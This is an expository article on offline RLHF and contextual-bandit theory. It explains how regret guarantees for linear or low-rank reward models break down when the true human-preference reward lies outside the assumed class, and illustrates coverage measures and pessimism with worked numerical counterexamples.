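# When the true reward lies outside the assumed linear or low-rank class: what happens to offline RLHF and bandit guarantees

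## Learning a reward from comparisons: features, span and coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A statistical model fitted to many such comparisons gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with a high reward. Offline RLHF uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training starts.

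Theoretical guarantees for offline RLHF bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, given the number of comparisons. Many assume that the reward has a particular structure, usually a weighted sum of known numerical features and sometimes low rank, which is a related restriction on how prompts and answers combine. People's preferences need not have either structure. When they don't, how much of a guarantee still holds depends on a few quantities, all of which can be defined in the simplest version of RLHF.

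### One prompt, one response, one comparison

A contextual bandit is a single-step decision problem in which the learner sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat RLHF this way in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, with the prompt x as the context and the whole response y as the action. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and the response to one prompt has no effect on the next.

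A policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The true reward r*(x, y) represents what people prefer, and nobody observes it directly. The value of a policy is the average true reward of its responses, and its regret is the value of the best policy minus its own. Some papers, including *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), instead measure regret against any chosen good policy, called a comparator. Because both definitions use the true reward, a policy can score very well on the fitted reward and still have high regret.

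*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates a comparison with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and the learner gets only that one bit of information from the comparison.

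The Bradley-Terry model connects the bit to the reward. It makes the chance that y₁ beats y₂ a function of the reward difference alone:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Reward is therefore on a log-odds scale, where an error of 1 is large. Bradley-Terry is also an assumption and may well be false of real annotators, but the theory discussed here keeps it and concerns only the class of rewards.

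Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all comparison probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can identify only the differences in reward between those responses. These differences are enough to choose the best response to the prompt.

The learner fits a reward r̂ by maximum likelihood, picking the reward under which the recorded preferences were most probable. Standard RLHF then chooses the policy that maximizes the average of r̂ minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy π_ref, the model before reward optimization. The KL term penalizes moving probability away from where π_ref had it, since an unrestrained policy may exploit weaknesses in r̂. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximizer as π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x,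 y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller regularization strength β lets the policy lie further from π_ref.

### The linear head and the assumption behind it

Maximum likelihood needs a set of candidate rewards to search. The usual theoretical choice starts from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. What remains turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers, the feature map φ(x, y). A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up:

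r_θ(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

The span of the features is the set of all rewards of this form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting the reward is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), with the annotator's choice as the label. The dimension d is large for a regression but tiny compared with the number of possible responses. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

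Keeping φ frozen is mostly a convenience for the proofs. Zhu and colleagues note in a footnote that the features of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training they take as their template, could be trained further during the reward step. Developers now usually train the whole reward network end to end, but some experiments do use frozen features. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted linear scorers to frozen 3,072-dimensional representations from a small Llama model, using 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each. The target rewards came from three larger reward models instead of people, and nothing in the set-up ensures that they lie in the span of the small model's features.

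Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class being fitted. For a linear class, this means some weight vector θ* satisfies r*(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y) for every prompt x and response y. Zhu and colleagues assume this, and Zhao and colleagues assume realizability for a general class of functions.

Realizability is a strong assumption. A weight vector has d entries, so the rewards of d prompt-response pairs with linearly independent features determine it completely. Under realizability, about four thousand well-chosen rewards from a LLaMA 7B-sized feature map would therefore fix the reward of every other prompt-response pair. Two responses with identical features must have identical rewards, even if people prefer one to the other. A reward that rises with some feature and then falls, as when readers want some explanation but not too much, is outside the span unless another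 feature captures this nonlinear relationship.

A reward class is misspecified when realizability fails, meaning that no member of the class equals r*. Whether realizability holds for real preferences and features is mostly unexamined. Lee and colleagues use a weaker version that allows any error depending only on the prompt, and they list even this version as something still to check in language-model applications.

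### Two ways to measure the miss

Pick any reward in the class. Its residual at a given prompt and response is what it gets wrong there:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − θ · φ(x, y).

A residual has a value at every response, but stating a theorem requires summarizing it as a single number. There are two common ways to do this.

The uniform error ε is the largest absolute residual over all prompts and responses, with the weight vector θ chosen to minimize it. Realizability is the case ε = 0. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this measure. The average error ε_avg is the root-mean-square residual under the distribution that produced the data, with θ chosen to minimize that residual instead, which can give a different θ. Lee and colleagues use the square of ε_avg.

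The average error never exceeds the uniform error, because the θ that keeps every residual below ε also keeps their average below ε. But the average error places no bound on the uniform error, as an example with three responses to one prompt shows. The only feature is the number of paragraphs of explanation in the response. Response A has none, B has one and C has two. People like B better than A and find C tedious. Annotators compared A with B many times but never saw C.

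| Response | Feature φ | True reward r* | Score with θ = 1 | Residual Δ | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | one half |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | one half |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | none |

With θ = 1 the fit on the data is perfect, so ε_avg = 0, because C has zero weight in the average. The uniform error is 1, attained at θ = 0, which misses both B and C by 1. Raising θ increases the error on C, and lowering it increases the error on B. (Comparisons don't determine an additive constant, and allowing one in the fit lowers ε to 3/4. The rest of the example stays the same.) Logistic regression on many A-against-B comparisons will settle near θ = 1. This gives C the top score, so a policy that maximizes the fitted reward always answers C, with a regret of 2.

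The example also works if C is rare rather than absent. If C makes up one response in 10,000, the residual of −3 adds 9/10,000 to the mean square, so ε_avg is at most 0.03, while ε is still 1.

Amortila and colleagues prefer the uniform error because it guarantees that the class contains at least one predictor whose errors stay small wherever the responses come from. An average error depends on a distribution, and the predictor that achieves it may concentrate its errors on responses that are rare in the training data but common in later use. Lee and colleagues face a milder form of this problem in their bounds, where one term contains the largest residual, weighted by the features, which the mean-square error alone cannot control.

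The average error has a practical advantage: data can provide evidence about it. Held-out comparisons from the same source can show a poor fit on the responses that source produces, but they cannot rule out a large ε, which may come entirely from responses the source does not produce.

Huang and colleagues measure the mean squared error of a particular reward model r̂ under the reference policy, a quantity easily confused with ε_avg. That error includes fitting errors from noise or too little data, which more comparisons can reduce. When the data come from the reference policy, no reward in the class can have an error below ε_avg.

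### Two kinds of coverage

Offline data are most informative about the responses they contain, and a new policy will produce different ones. Coverage is the general term for how well the data inform the learner about a given policy. The theory uses two quite different notions of coverage.

Feature coverage asks whether the comparisons varied the features in the directions that the policy's responses need. Collect the feature difference of each comparison and average their outer products:

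Σ = average over comparisons of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀))ᵀ.

This is the data covariance. For a feature difference v that matters to the policy, say between its response and some baseline response, the coverage measure is the norm weighted by the inverse covariance:

‖v‖ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

A small value means good coverage. With a single feature, the formula is the size of v divided by the typical size of the differences in the data. If the annotators' pairs never differed in some direction, Σ has no inverse. Theorists then add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ, and the norm of any v with a component in that direction grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero. Zhu and colleagues use this norm to set the size of the penalty in pessimism, the rule of choosing the policy with the best lower confidence bound on reward.

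The norm has to be taken of a difference between feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a prompt with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison between them has the difference (0, 1) up to sign, so the data contain no variation in the first feature, and the norm of (1, 1) alone diverges. The norm of the difference is at most 1. Both responses share the first feature, so its weight doesn't affect the choice between them, and the divergence doesn't reflect any difficulty in making that choice. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features, and as a rule of thumb they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

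Response coverage ignores features and looks at probabilities. Write π_data for the policy that produced the responses in the data; many papers, Zhao and colleagues among them, simply take it to be the reference policy. The response coverage of a policy π is the mean squared probability ratio:

C(π) = average of (π(y | x) / π_data(y | x))², with y drawn from π_data.

We get the same number if we draw y from π instead and average the plain ratio, which is how Huang and colleagues write it for a single prompt. The smallest possible value is 1, which π_data attains. If a policy always gives the same response, C(π) is one over the probability of that response under π_data. If that probability is zero, C(π) is infinite by a convention that Lee and colleagues state explicitly.

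This standard can be hard to meet for text. If a response has 200 tokens (words or word pieces), each with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. A policy that always produces this response therefore has C(π) above a billion, even though each token was likely. Policies that spread their probability over many responses have a much lower C(π). For example, a policy that samples from π_data and keeps only the best responses, which together have 1% of the probability under π_data, has C(π) = 100.

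Feature coverage and response coverage can disagree completely, as they do in the paragraph example. All comparisons there were between A and B, whose features differ by 1, so Σ = 1. The features of B and C also differ by 1, and this difference has norm 1. Feature coverage is therefore as good for C against B as for A against B. But the response coverage of the policy that always answers C is infinite, because π_data never gives C.

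Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, explain why the more generous measure is useful. If a response is rare in the data but common under the best policy, the probability ratio is very large. The learner can still estimate that response's reward well if the data contain plenty of another response that every reward function in the class scores nearly the same.

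The opposite disagreement is less severe. A policy with finite response coverage gives only responses that π_data can also give, so with enough comparisons the data will contain the feature directions the policy needs, though perhaps weakly. The two measures can still differ greatly in size. For a closely related pair of measures, Zhao and colleagues note that neither bounds the other up to a constant factor, and their inequality from response coverage to feature coverage includes a factor of the number of prompts times the number of responses.

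In the example, neither the norm nor the response coverage depends on the true reward of C. If people had loved long explanations, so that C was worth 2, the true reward would have been in the class and C would have been the correct answer. The norm would still have been 1 and the response coverage still infinite. The argument from similar features requires the true reward to be in the class, and it is not when C is worth −1.

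## How a linear reward extends a guarantee to responses nobody compared

Under realizability, comparisons between a few responses are evidence about all the others. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic maximum likelihood method relies on this, and its regret bound can be small even against a policy whose responses no annotator has seen.

### From the fitted weights to a cautious policy

The method begins with the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to n comparisons, restricted to weight vectors of length at most B. The result is an estimate θ̂ of the true weights θ*. Let uᵢ be the feature difference between the two responses in comparison i. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

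√(average over comparisons of ((θ̂ − θ*) · uᵢ)²) ≤ ρ, where ρ = c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

and c is a fixed constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences on the pairs that annotators compared. Four times as many comparisons halve ρ. (If the data never vary some feature direction, the multiple λ of the identity matrix in the covariance adds a term λB² under the root. Choosing λ proportional to 1/n preserves the rate.)

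The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences the class allows. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. If reward differences can reach 3, 1/γ is about 22. If they can reach 6, 1/γ is about 405, and getting the same ρ takes over 300 times as many comparisons.

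The learner can compute θ̂ and ρ, but not θ*. It collects all the weight vectors whose reward differences on the compared pairs are within ρ of those given by θ̂, in root mean square. These vectors form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, narrow in directions where the compared pairs often differed and long in directions where they rarely did.

Next the learner gives each policy the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid allow. Write φ̄(π) for the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v for the reference vector that Zhu and colleagues subtract from all features. The pessimistic value is

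P(π) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − ρ · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖,

the estimated value minus a penalty proportional to the feature-coverage norm. (The formula ignores the limit B on the length of the weights, which can only raise the minimum.) Because the penalty applies to the average feature vector, unusual features on one prompt can cancel unusual features on another. The learner then picks the policy with the highest P.

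Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be possible to implement this procedure directly when the reward is a neural network. They regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original policy as a practical substitute.

### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ has

regret ≤ 2ρ · ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖,

where π* is the best policy. For a fixed γ the regret is therefore of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times the feature coverage of π*. The same statement holds with any other comparator in place of π*.

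The proof is short. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy, measured relative to v like P. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − P(π*)] + [P(π*) − P(π̂)] + [P(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value of all policies. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*, since a minimum over the ellipsoid cannot exceed the value at θ*. Only V(π*) − P(π*) remains. The factor 2ρ appears because θ* and the worst-case weights each lie within ρ of θ̂.

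This bound does not depend on how well the data cover the features of π̂. For a greedy learner, however, which maximizes the estimate θ̂ · φ̄(π) without a penalty, the last bracket is the amount by which it overrates the policy it chose. That amount can be large if the data cover the policy badly.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, once n is large enough, every learner has a regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose feature coverage is at most Λ. So as long as the reward is linear, no other method can improve on the worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

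### A counterexample with four responses

Zhu and colleagues show the difference between the greedy and pessimistic policies with a single prompt and four responses. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is 0 for every response and is included only because the method requires the weights to sum to zero. Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. Nobody compares a₄, the best response.

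| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons including it | Norm of its difference from a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 | about √(n + 1) |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n | √n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | √(n/(n − 1)) |

The greedy policy can fail because the data compare a₂ and a₃ only once. Response a₃ is better by 1, but the annotator still prefers a₂ with probability σ(−1), about 27%. Nothing else in the data gives information about the first weight, so if the annotator prefers a₂, the fit normally makes θ̂₁ positive. The fitted rewards are θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ for a₁, θ̂₁ for a₂, 0 for a₃ and θ̂₂ for a₄. When θ̂₁ is positive, a₁ scores higher than a₄ and a₂ scores higher than a₃. The greedy policy therefore chooses a₁ or a₂, with a regret of 1 or 1.1.

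More data don't help, because the extra comparisons are all between a₁ and a₂. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected regret of the greedy policy is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof assumes n is above 500, but smaller n makes little difference. After a win for a₂, the limit on the length of the weights can prevent θ̂₁ from being positive only if a₁ also beat a₂ in more than 80% of their comparisons. The chance of that is at most about 2%, so the expected regret is actually at least 0.26.

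If the pessimistic policy uses the features of a₃ as its reference vector, P(a₃) is 0. When the ellipsoid contains θ*, P(a₂) is at most −1 and P(a₁) at most −0.9, so the policy chooses neither. The penalty for a₂ is ρ√n, which doesn't shrink as n grows because ρ shrinks like 1/√n. The norm for a₄ is close to 1 (the proof prints it as n/(n − 1), without the square root), so its penalty is about ρ and vanishes as n grows. Once ρ falls below about 0.05, P(a₄) is certain to be positive and the policy answers a₄, with no regret. Before that it may answer a₃, with a regret of only 0.1.

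How often a response is compared is a poor guide to its feature coverage here. With n = 10,000, the norm is 100 for a₂, which is in every comparison, and about 1 for a₄, which is in none.

### Where the proof needs the reward to be linear

The proof uses realizability in two steps. One is the claim that the ellipsoid contains the true weights, θ*. At θ*, the predicted probability of each choice equals the annotators' actual probability, so the prediction errors have mean zero. Over n comparisons, these errors give the logistic loss a gradient of order √(d/n) at θ*. The loss has curvature of at least γ, which limits how far its minimum can be from θ*. If no weight vector reproduces the annotators' probabilities, there is no θ* for the ellipsoid to contain.

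The other step goes from the weights to the rewards. Under realizability the true reward difference between any two responses is θ* · w, where w is the difference of their features. For any other weights θ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|(θ* − θ) · w| ≤ (root-mean-square disagreement on the compared pairs) × ‖w‖.

The inequality holds for every vector w, including the feature difference between two responses that appear nowhere in the data. A fit that is accurate on the compared pairs is therefore accurate on every other pair, up to the factor ‖w‖.

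In the four-response example the step comes down to one equation:

r*(a₄) − r*(a₃) = r*(a₁) − r*(a₂).

Both sides equal the second weight, so annotators who compare a₁ with a₂ thousands of times are also measuring how much better a₄ is than a₃. This inference depends entirely on the equation, because the reward of a₄ does not affect the probabilities of their choices.

More generally, suppose that w is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences, w = c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ. If the reward is linear, the reward difference along w is the same weighted sum of the reward differences that annotators judged, even when the comparisons concern different prompts. Many choices of coefficients may give the same w, and ‖w‖² is n times the smallest possible value of c₁² + … + cₙ². For a₄ against a₃, the n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ each get a coefficient of 1/(n − 1), so their noise averages out. For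 a₂ against a₃, a single comparison gets a coefficient of 1, and its noise is not averaged out.

This is why infinite response coverage does not weaken the regret bound. The policy that always answers a₄ has C(π) = ∞, but the bound depends on the policy only through its average feature vector, and a₄ has the same features whether or not the data policy ever produces it. How often the data policy gives a response matters only through the feature differences that response contributes to Σ.

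### Reward classes that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. The error bound then has a term that grows with the curvature of the reward function and doesn't vanish as n increases. They leave removing this term as an open problem. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the term by working directly with rewards instead of distances between parameters.

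Zhan and colleagues' learner fits the most likely reward in a class and keeps every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. This set replaces the ellipsoid. For each reward in the set, the learner computes a policy's value minus the average reward of responses from a reference distribution. The policy's score is the smallest of these differences. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons determine only reward differences. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two responses in each recorded pair as the reference, because the guarantee then implies that the learned policy is at least as good as that distribution.

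Coverage now depends on the class. For a candidate reward r, let e = r* − r be its error, leaving out the prompt to keep the formula short. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

K(π) = the largest value, over all r in the class, of (average of e(y) − e(y′)) / √(average of (e(y₁) − e(y₀))²),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator y comes from π and y′ from the reference distribution, while y₁ and y₀ are the two responses in a recorded comparison. K(π) is large if some candidate fits the compared pairs well and still undervalues π badly.

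Under realizability, Zhan and colleagues bound the regret against π by a constant times

κ · K(π) · √(log(N/δ)/n).

Here κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference function, like 1/γ above. N measures the size of the class, and log N is roughly d for a linear class. If the average in the denominator of K(π) runs over the recorded comparisons, then for a linear class K(π) is at most the norm of Zhu and colleagues, so the general theorem recovers the linear one up to logarithmic factors.

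In the four-response example, K depends strongly on the class. For the linear class, with a₃ as the reference, K is √(n/(n − 1)) for the policy that always answers a₄. If the class contains all functions, K is infinite for the same data and policy, because one candidate agrees with r* on a₁, a₂ and a₃ but gives a₄ a lower reward, so it makes no error on the compared pairs. Enlarging a class can never reduce K, since the maximum then includes more candidates. If a class is enlarged to make realizability more plausible, the data may therefore cover fewer policies.

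Response coverage bounds K from above. If the reference distribution is the one y₀ was drawn from, and y₁ was drawn from the data policy, then K(π) ≤ √C(π) for every class, by Cauchy–Schwarz. (Zhan and colleagues state this with the largest probability ratio, which is at least C(π).) Finite response coverage is therefore sufficient for the guarantee with any class that contains r*, though a restrictive class can make it unnecessary.

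Without such a restriction, any regret guarantee must depend on the probability ratio. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the only assumption is that the largest ratio is at most M, any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order √((M − 1)/n) for large n. They also construct problems where the total reward is a sum of single-step rewards and the data cover each step well individually, but the regret stays above a positive constant for any number of comparisons.

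### How the two kinds of coverage compare

In their 2025 work on KL-regularized bandits, Zhao and colleagues use a stricter form of feature coverage. Their method penalizes each response separately, so they measure coverage for each response. For every pair of rewards in the class, they divide the squared disagreement on that response by the mean squared disagreement under the data policy, and they take the largest ratio. Their coefficient D² is the average of this number over the optimal policy's responses. K(π) instead uses a single candidate reward for the whole policy. They also compare D² with the largest probability ratio between the optimal policy and the data policy, and give one linear example where D² is larger and one where it is smaller.

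In one example, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The data policy produces the third with probability 1/M and the other two with equal probability. The true weights are (1, 1), so the third response is the best, and the regularization strength is set so that the optimal policy produces it half the time. The probability ratio is then M/2, which has no upper limit, but D² never exceeds 12 because the rare response's features are the sum of the two common responses' features.

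In the other example, each of the d responses has its own feature, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another. The data policy nearly always gives the same response, and the optimal policy gives about half of the rare ones M times as often as the data policy does. D² is then about dM, up to a constant. This is close to the largest value possible for a linear class, because D² averages d over the data policy's own responses, and a policy that never exceeds the data policy's probabilities by more than a factor of M therefore has an average of at most dM. Neither measure bounds the other up to a constant, but D² can exceed the probability ratio by at most a factor of d, while the ratio can exceed D² without limit.

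Zhao and colleagues use both measures to bound the number of samples needed to get regret on the KL-regularized objective below a target τ. On the order of D² · log N/(βτ) samples are sufficient. Their lower bound has the same form, with the probability ratio in place of D². They prove it using problems with two responses per prompt, where the reward of the rarer response varies freely from prompt to prompt, so no shared structure can make up for its rarity.

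Standard KL regularization also rules out the infinite case when the data come from the reference policy. The optimal policy then gives only responses that the reference policy can give, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed exp(1/β). This bound is about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so feature coverage may still be a much better measure.

Reversing the KL divergence removes this protection. Zhao and colleagues studied that version in 2026 and pointed out that its penalty stays finite when a policy gives responses the reference policy never gives. The data may then fail to determine the optimal policy, unless an assumption such as linearity links the rewards of different responses. Their bound assumes that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. It multiplies D² by the probability ratio, and good feature coverage does not compensate for a large ratio in that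 bound.

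## What happens to the fit and to pessimism when the true reward is outside the span

The regret bound for pessimism depends on the true weights θ*, but a reward outside the span has no such weights. The logistic regression estimate still converges as comparisons accumulate, to the in-class reward closest to the true one on the compared pairs, so the limit changes with the choice of pairs.

### The target of the fit depends on the pairs

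For each compared pair, let p* be the true probability that the first response wins and p_θ the probability that the weights θ predict. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the weights that minimize

average over comparisons of KL(p* ‖ p_θ).

The KL divergence here is between two win probabilities, and it is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation uses only the Bradley-Terry model and the number of comparisons of each pair, so it also holds for a linear reward.

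If some weights reproduce every win probability, every term is zero at those weights, no matter how often annotators compared each pair. Otherwise the fit is a compromise in which each pair counts in proportion to its number of comparisons.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The linear reward has one feature, with values 1, −1 and 0, so every reward in the class has the form (θ, −θ, 0). A negative θ correctly ranks the second response highest, while a positive θ ranks the first highest. Comparisons between the first and third responses favor a positive θ, and the other two pairs favor a negative one. When first-against-third comparisons dominate the data, the fit ranks the first response above the second, even with unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. If the rest of the data is split evenly between the other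 two pairs, this happens once first-against-third comparisons make up about 65% of the total. Annotators have compared every pair in this example, so the error isn't caused by unseen responses.

The same effect occurs in ordinary regression. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits straight lines to the curve x². The best line has slope 0 when x is uniform on [−1, 1], slope 1 on [0, 1], and slope −1 on [−1, 0]. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) shows more generally that least-squares slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true function is nonlinear. This suggests checking a reward model by fitting it to differently chosen sets of pairs. If the fits disagree by more than noise can explain, the class is misspecified. Agreement is weaker evidence that the class is correct, because it only concerns the kinds of pairs in the data.

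### With unlimited data, the error is the residual

The algebra is simplest for least squares. Suppose annotators reported noisy reward differences instead of choices, and the learner regressed them on the feature differences. Amortila and colleagues describe the limit of least squares as a projection: the fit converges to the member of the class with the smallest mean squared error under the training distribution. Call its weights θ̄ and use them to define the residual:

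r*(x, y) = θ̄ · φ(x, y) + Δ(x, y).

Now take any two responses to a prompt, whether or not anyone compared them. Let w be the difference between their features and δ the difference between their residuals. The error of the estimate θ̂ on this pair is

(true reward difference) − θ̂ · w = (θ̄ − θ̂) · w + δ.

The term (θ̄ − θ̂) · w is estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to ‖w‖/√n, but δ doesn't depend on n. With unlimited data, θ̂ equals θ̄ and the error is exactly δ.

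In a least-squares fit, the products of the residuals and the feature differences must average to zero over the compared pairs, since otherwise a different θ would fit better. On all other pairs, δ can be anything. Logistic regression satisfies a similar condition, with errors in win probability in place of errors in reward.

The confidence ellipsoid still shrinks like 1/√n and, with some adjustment to its width, is a valid confidence set for θ̄. More data therefore concentrates it around θ̄, whose predictions are off by δ. The formula for ρ does not account for this error. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that using linear guarantees with arbitrary deep-network features "can produce misleading confidence".

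### A constructed example: reward that depends on length

The following example is constructed, not taken from data. The only feature is length x, in hundreds of words beyond the shortest acceptable answer. The true reward is x − x²/4, which rises until x = 2 and then falls. Four responses are available, with lengths 0, 1, 2 and 6. Annotators compare lengths 0, 1 and 2 with each other equally often and never see length 6. The learner regresses reward differences on length differences, which gives the slope

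(1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 3/6 = 0.5.

| Pair | Length difference | True reward difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 against 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 against 2 (never compared) | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The fit predicts that the reward at length 6 is 2 higher than at length 2, but the true reward is 4 lower. The true difference is therefore 6 below the prediction, which matches the residual of −6 at length 6, since the residual at length 2 is zero. Fitting to annotators' choices instead of reward differences would barely change the result, because logistic regression gives a slope of about 0.497. With that slope, the model gives length 6 an 88% chance of beating length 2, when the true chance is about 2%.

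Pessimism doesn't prevent this. The average squared length difference in the data is Σ = 2, so the norm of the difference between lengths 6 and 2 is 4/√2, or about 2.83. That is only twice the norm for 2 against 0, a pair that annotators compared thousands of times. With n = 10,000 and a confidence constant of 1, ρ is 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.03. The pessimistic advantage of length 6 is still 1.97, so the pessimistic policy chooses length 6 and has a regret of 4. The confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.493 to 0.507, and every slope in it ranks length 6 first because all of them are positive. A million comparisons would reduce the penalty to 0.003. The penalty falls below the estimated advantage of 2 as soon as n exceeds two, so it can prevent the mistake only when there are almost no data.

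The fit looks respectable on the compared pairs, with predicted win probabilities off by about six percentage points on two pairs and correct on the third. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains why this is typical. A wrong linear model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs, because a straight line approximates most curves well over a short distance. With 10,000 comparisons a statistician could detect the six-point errors, but couldn't tell from them how large the error is at length 6.

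A few comparisons involving length 6 don't correct the ranking either. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons are between length 6 and length 2, with length 6 losing by 4 each time, and the rest are spread evenly as before. The slope falls only to 0.39, so the fit still predicts that length 6 beats length 2 by 1.55. The penalty is still about 0.03, and the pessimistic policy still answers with length 6. The least-squares slope turns negative only when more than one in 17 comparisons are of this kind. Logistic regression needs about one in nine, because a loss by 4 and a loss by 2 look much the same in win-or-lose data.

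If all four pairs in the table are equally common, the slope is about −0.59, so the policy answers with length 0 and its regret is 1. No choice of pairs makes the fit rank length 2 first, because a straight line always has its maximum at one end of the range.

When a system collects new data with its own policy, this dependence can create a loop. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) models an AI system that fits a misspecified class to the data its policy generates, using the same KL criterion, and then chooses the best action under the fit. The paper shows that the system can settle on a bad action or keep cycling. The length example cycles if each round compares only the current answer with length 2. When the current answer has length 6, the slope is −1 and the next policy answers with length 0. Comparing length 0 with length 2 then gives a slope of 0.5, and the policy returns to length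 6. Offline RLHF stops after one fit, so its result depends on where in such a cycle the data came from.

### Where the regret comes from

The proof of the pessimistic bound split the regret into three brackets. That split is an identity and needs no assumption about the reward. Let S(π) be the score by which the learner ranks policies, either the fitted value or the pessimistic value P(π). For any comparator π_c and chosen policy π̂,

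V(π_c) − V(π̂) = [V(π_c) − S(π_c)] + [S(π_c) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The brackets are the error on the comparator, the optimization error (never positive if the learner maximizes S) and the error on the chosen policy. Jin, Yang and Wang derived this split for multi-step decisions in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), and theorists still use it, for example in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

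Jin and colleagues call the error on the chosen policy "spurious correlation". The comparator is fixed before the data arrive, so unbiased noise in its estimated value averages to zero. But the chosen policy depends on the same data as the errors, and maximizing the estimate favours responses whose errors happen to be positive. They illustrate this with a bandit where every action has a true mean of zero and the learner picks the action with the highest sample average. With 100 actions, each observed once with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest average is about 2.5 in expectation, and with 10,000 observations of each action it falls to about 0.025.

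More data removes error on the chosen policy that comes from noise, but not error that comes from misspecification. The table gives this split for the length example, with all values measured relative to the comparator, length 2.

| | Greedy, unlimited data | Pessimistic, n = 10,000 | Pessimistic, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the comparator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimization error | −2 | −1.972 | −1.997 |
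| Error on the chosen policy | 6 | 5.972 | 5.997 |
| Regret | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The data cover the comparator well. The comparator always gives a response of length 2, and a third of the responses in the data have that length, so C(π) = 3. The learner makes no error on this policy. Under realizability, this coverage would be enough for small regret, because the error on the chosen policy could not be positive. In the length example, that error is almost 6, and the comparator's coverage has no effect on it.

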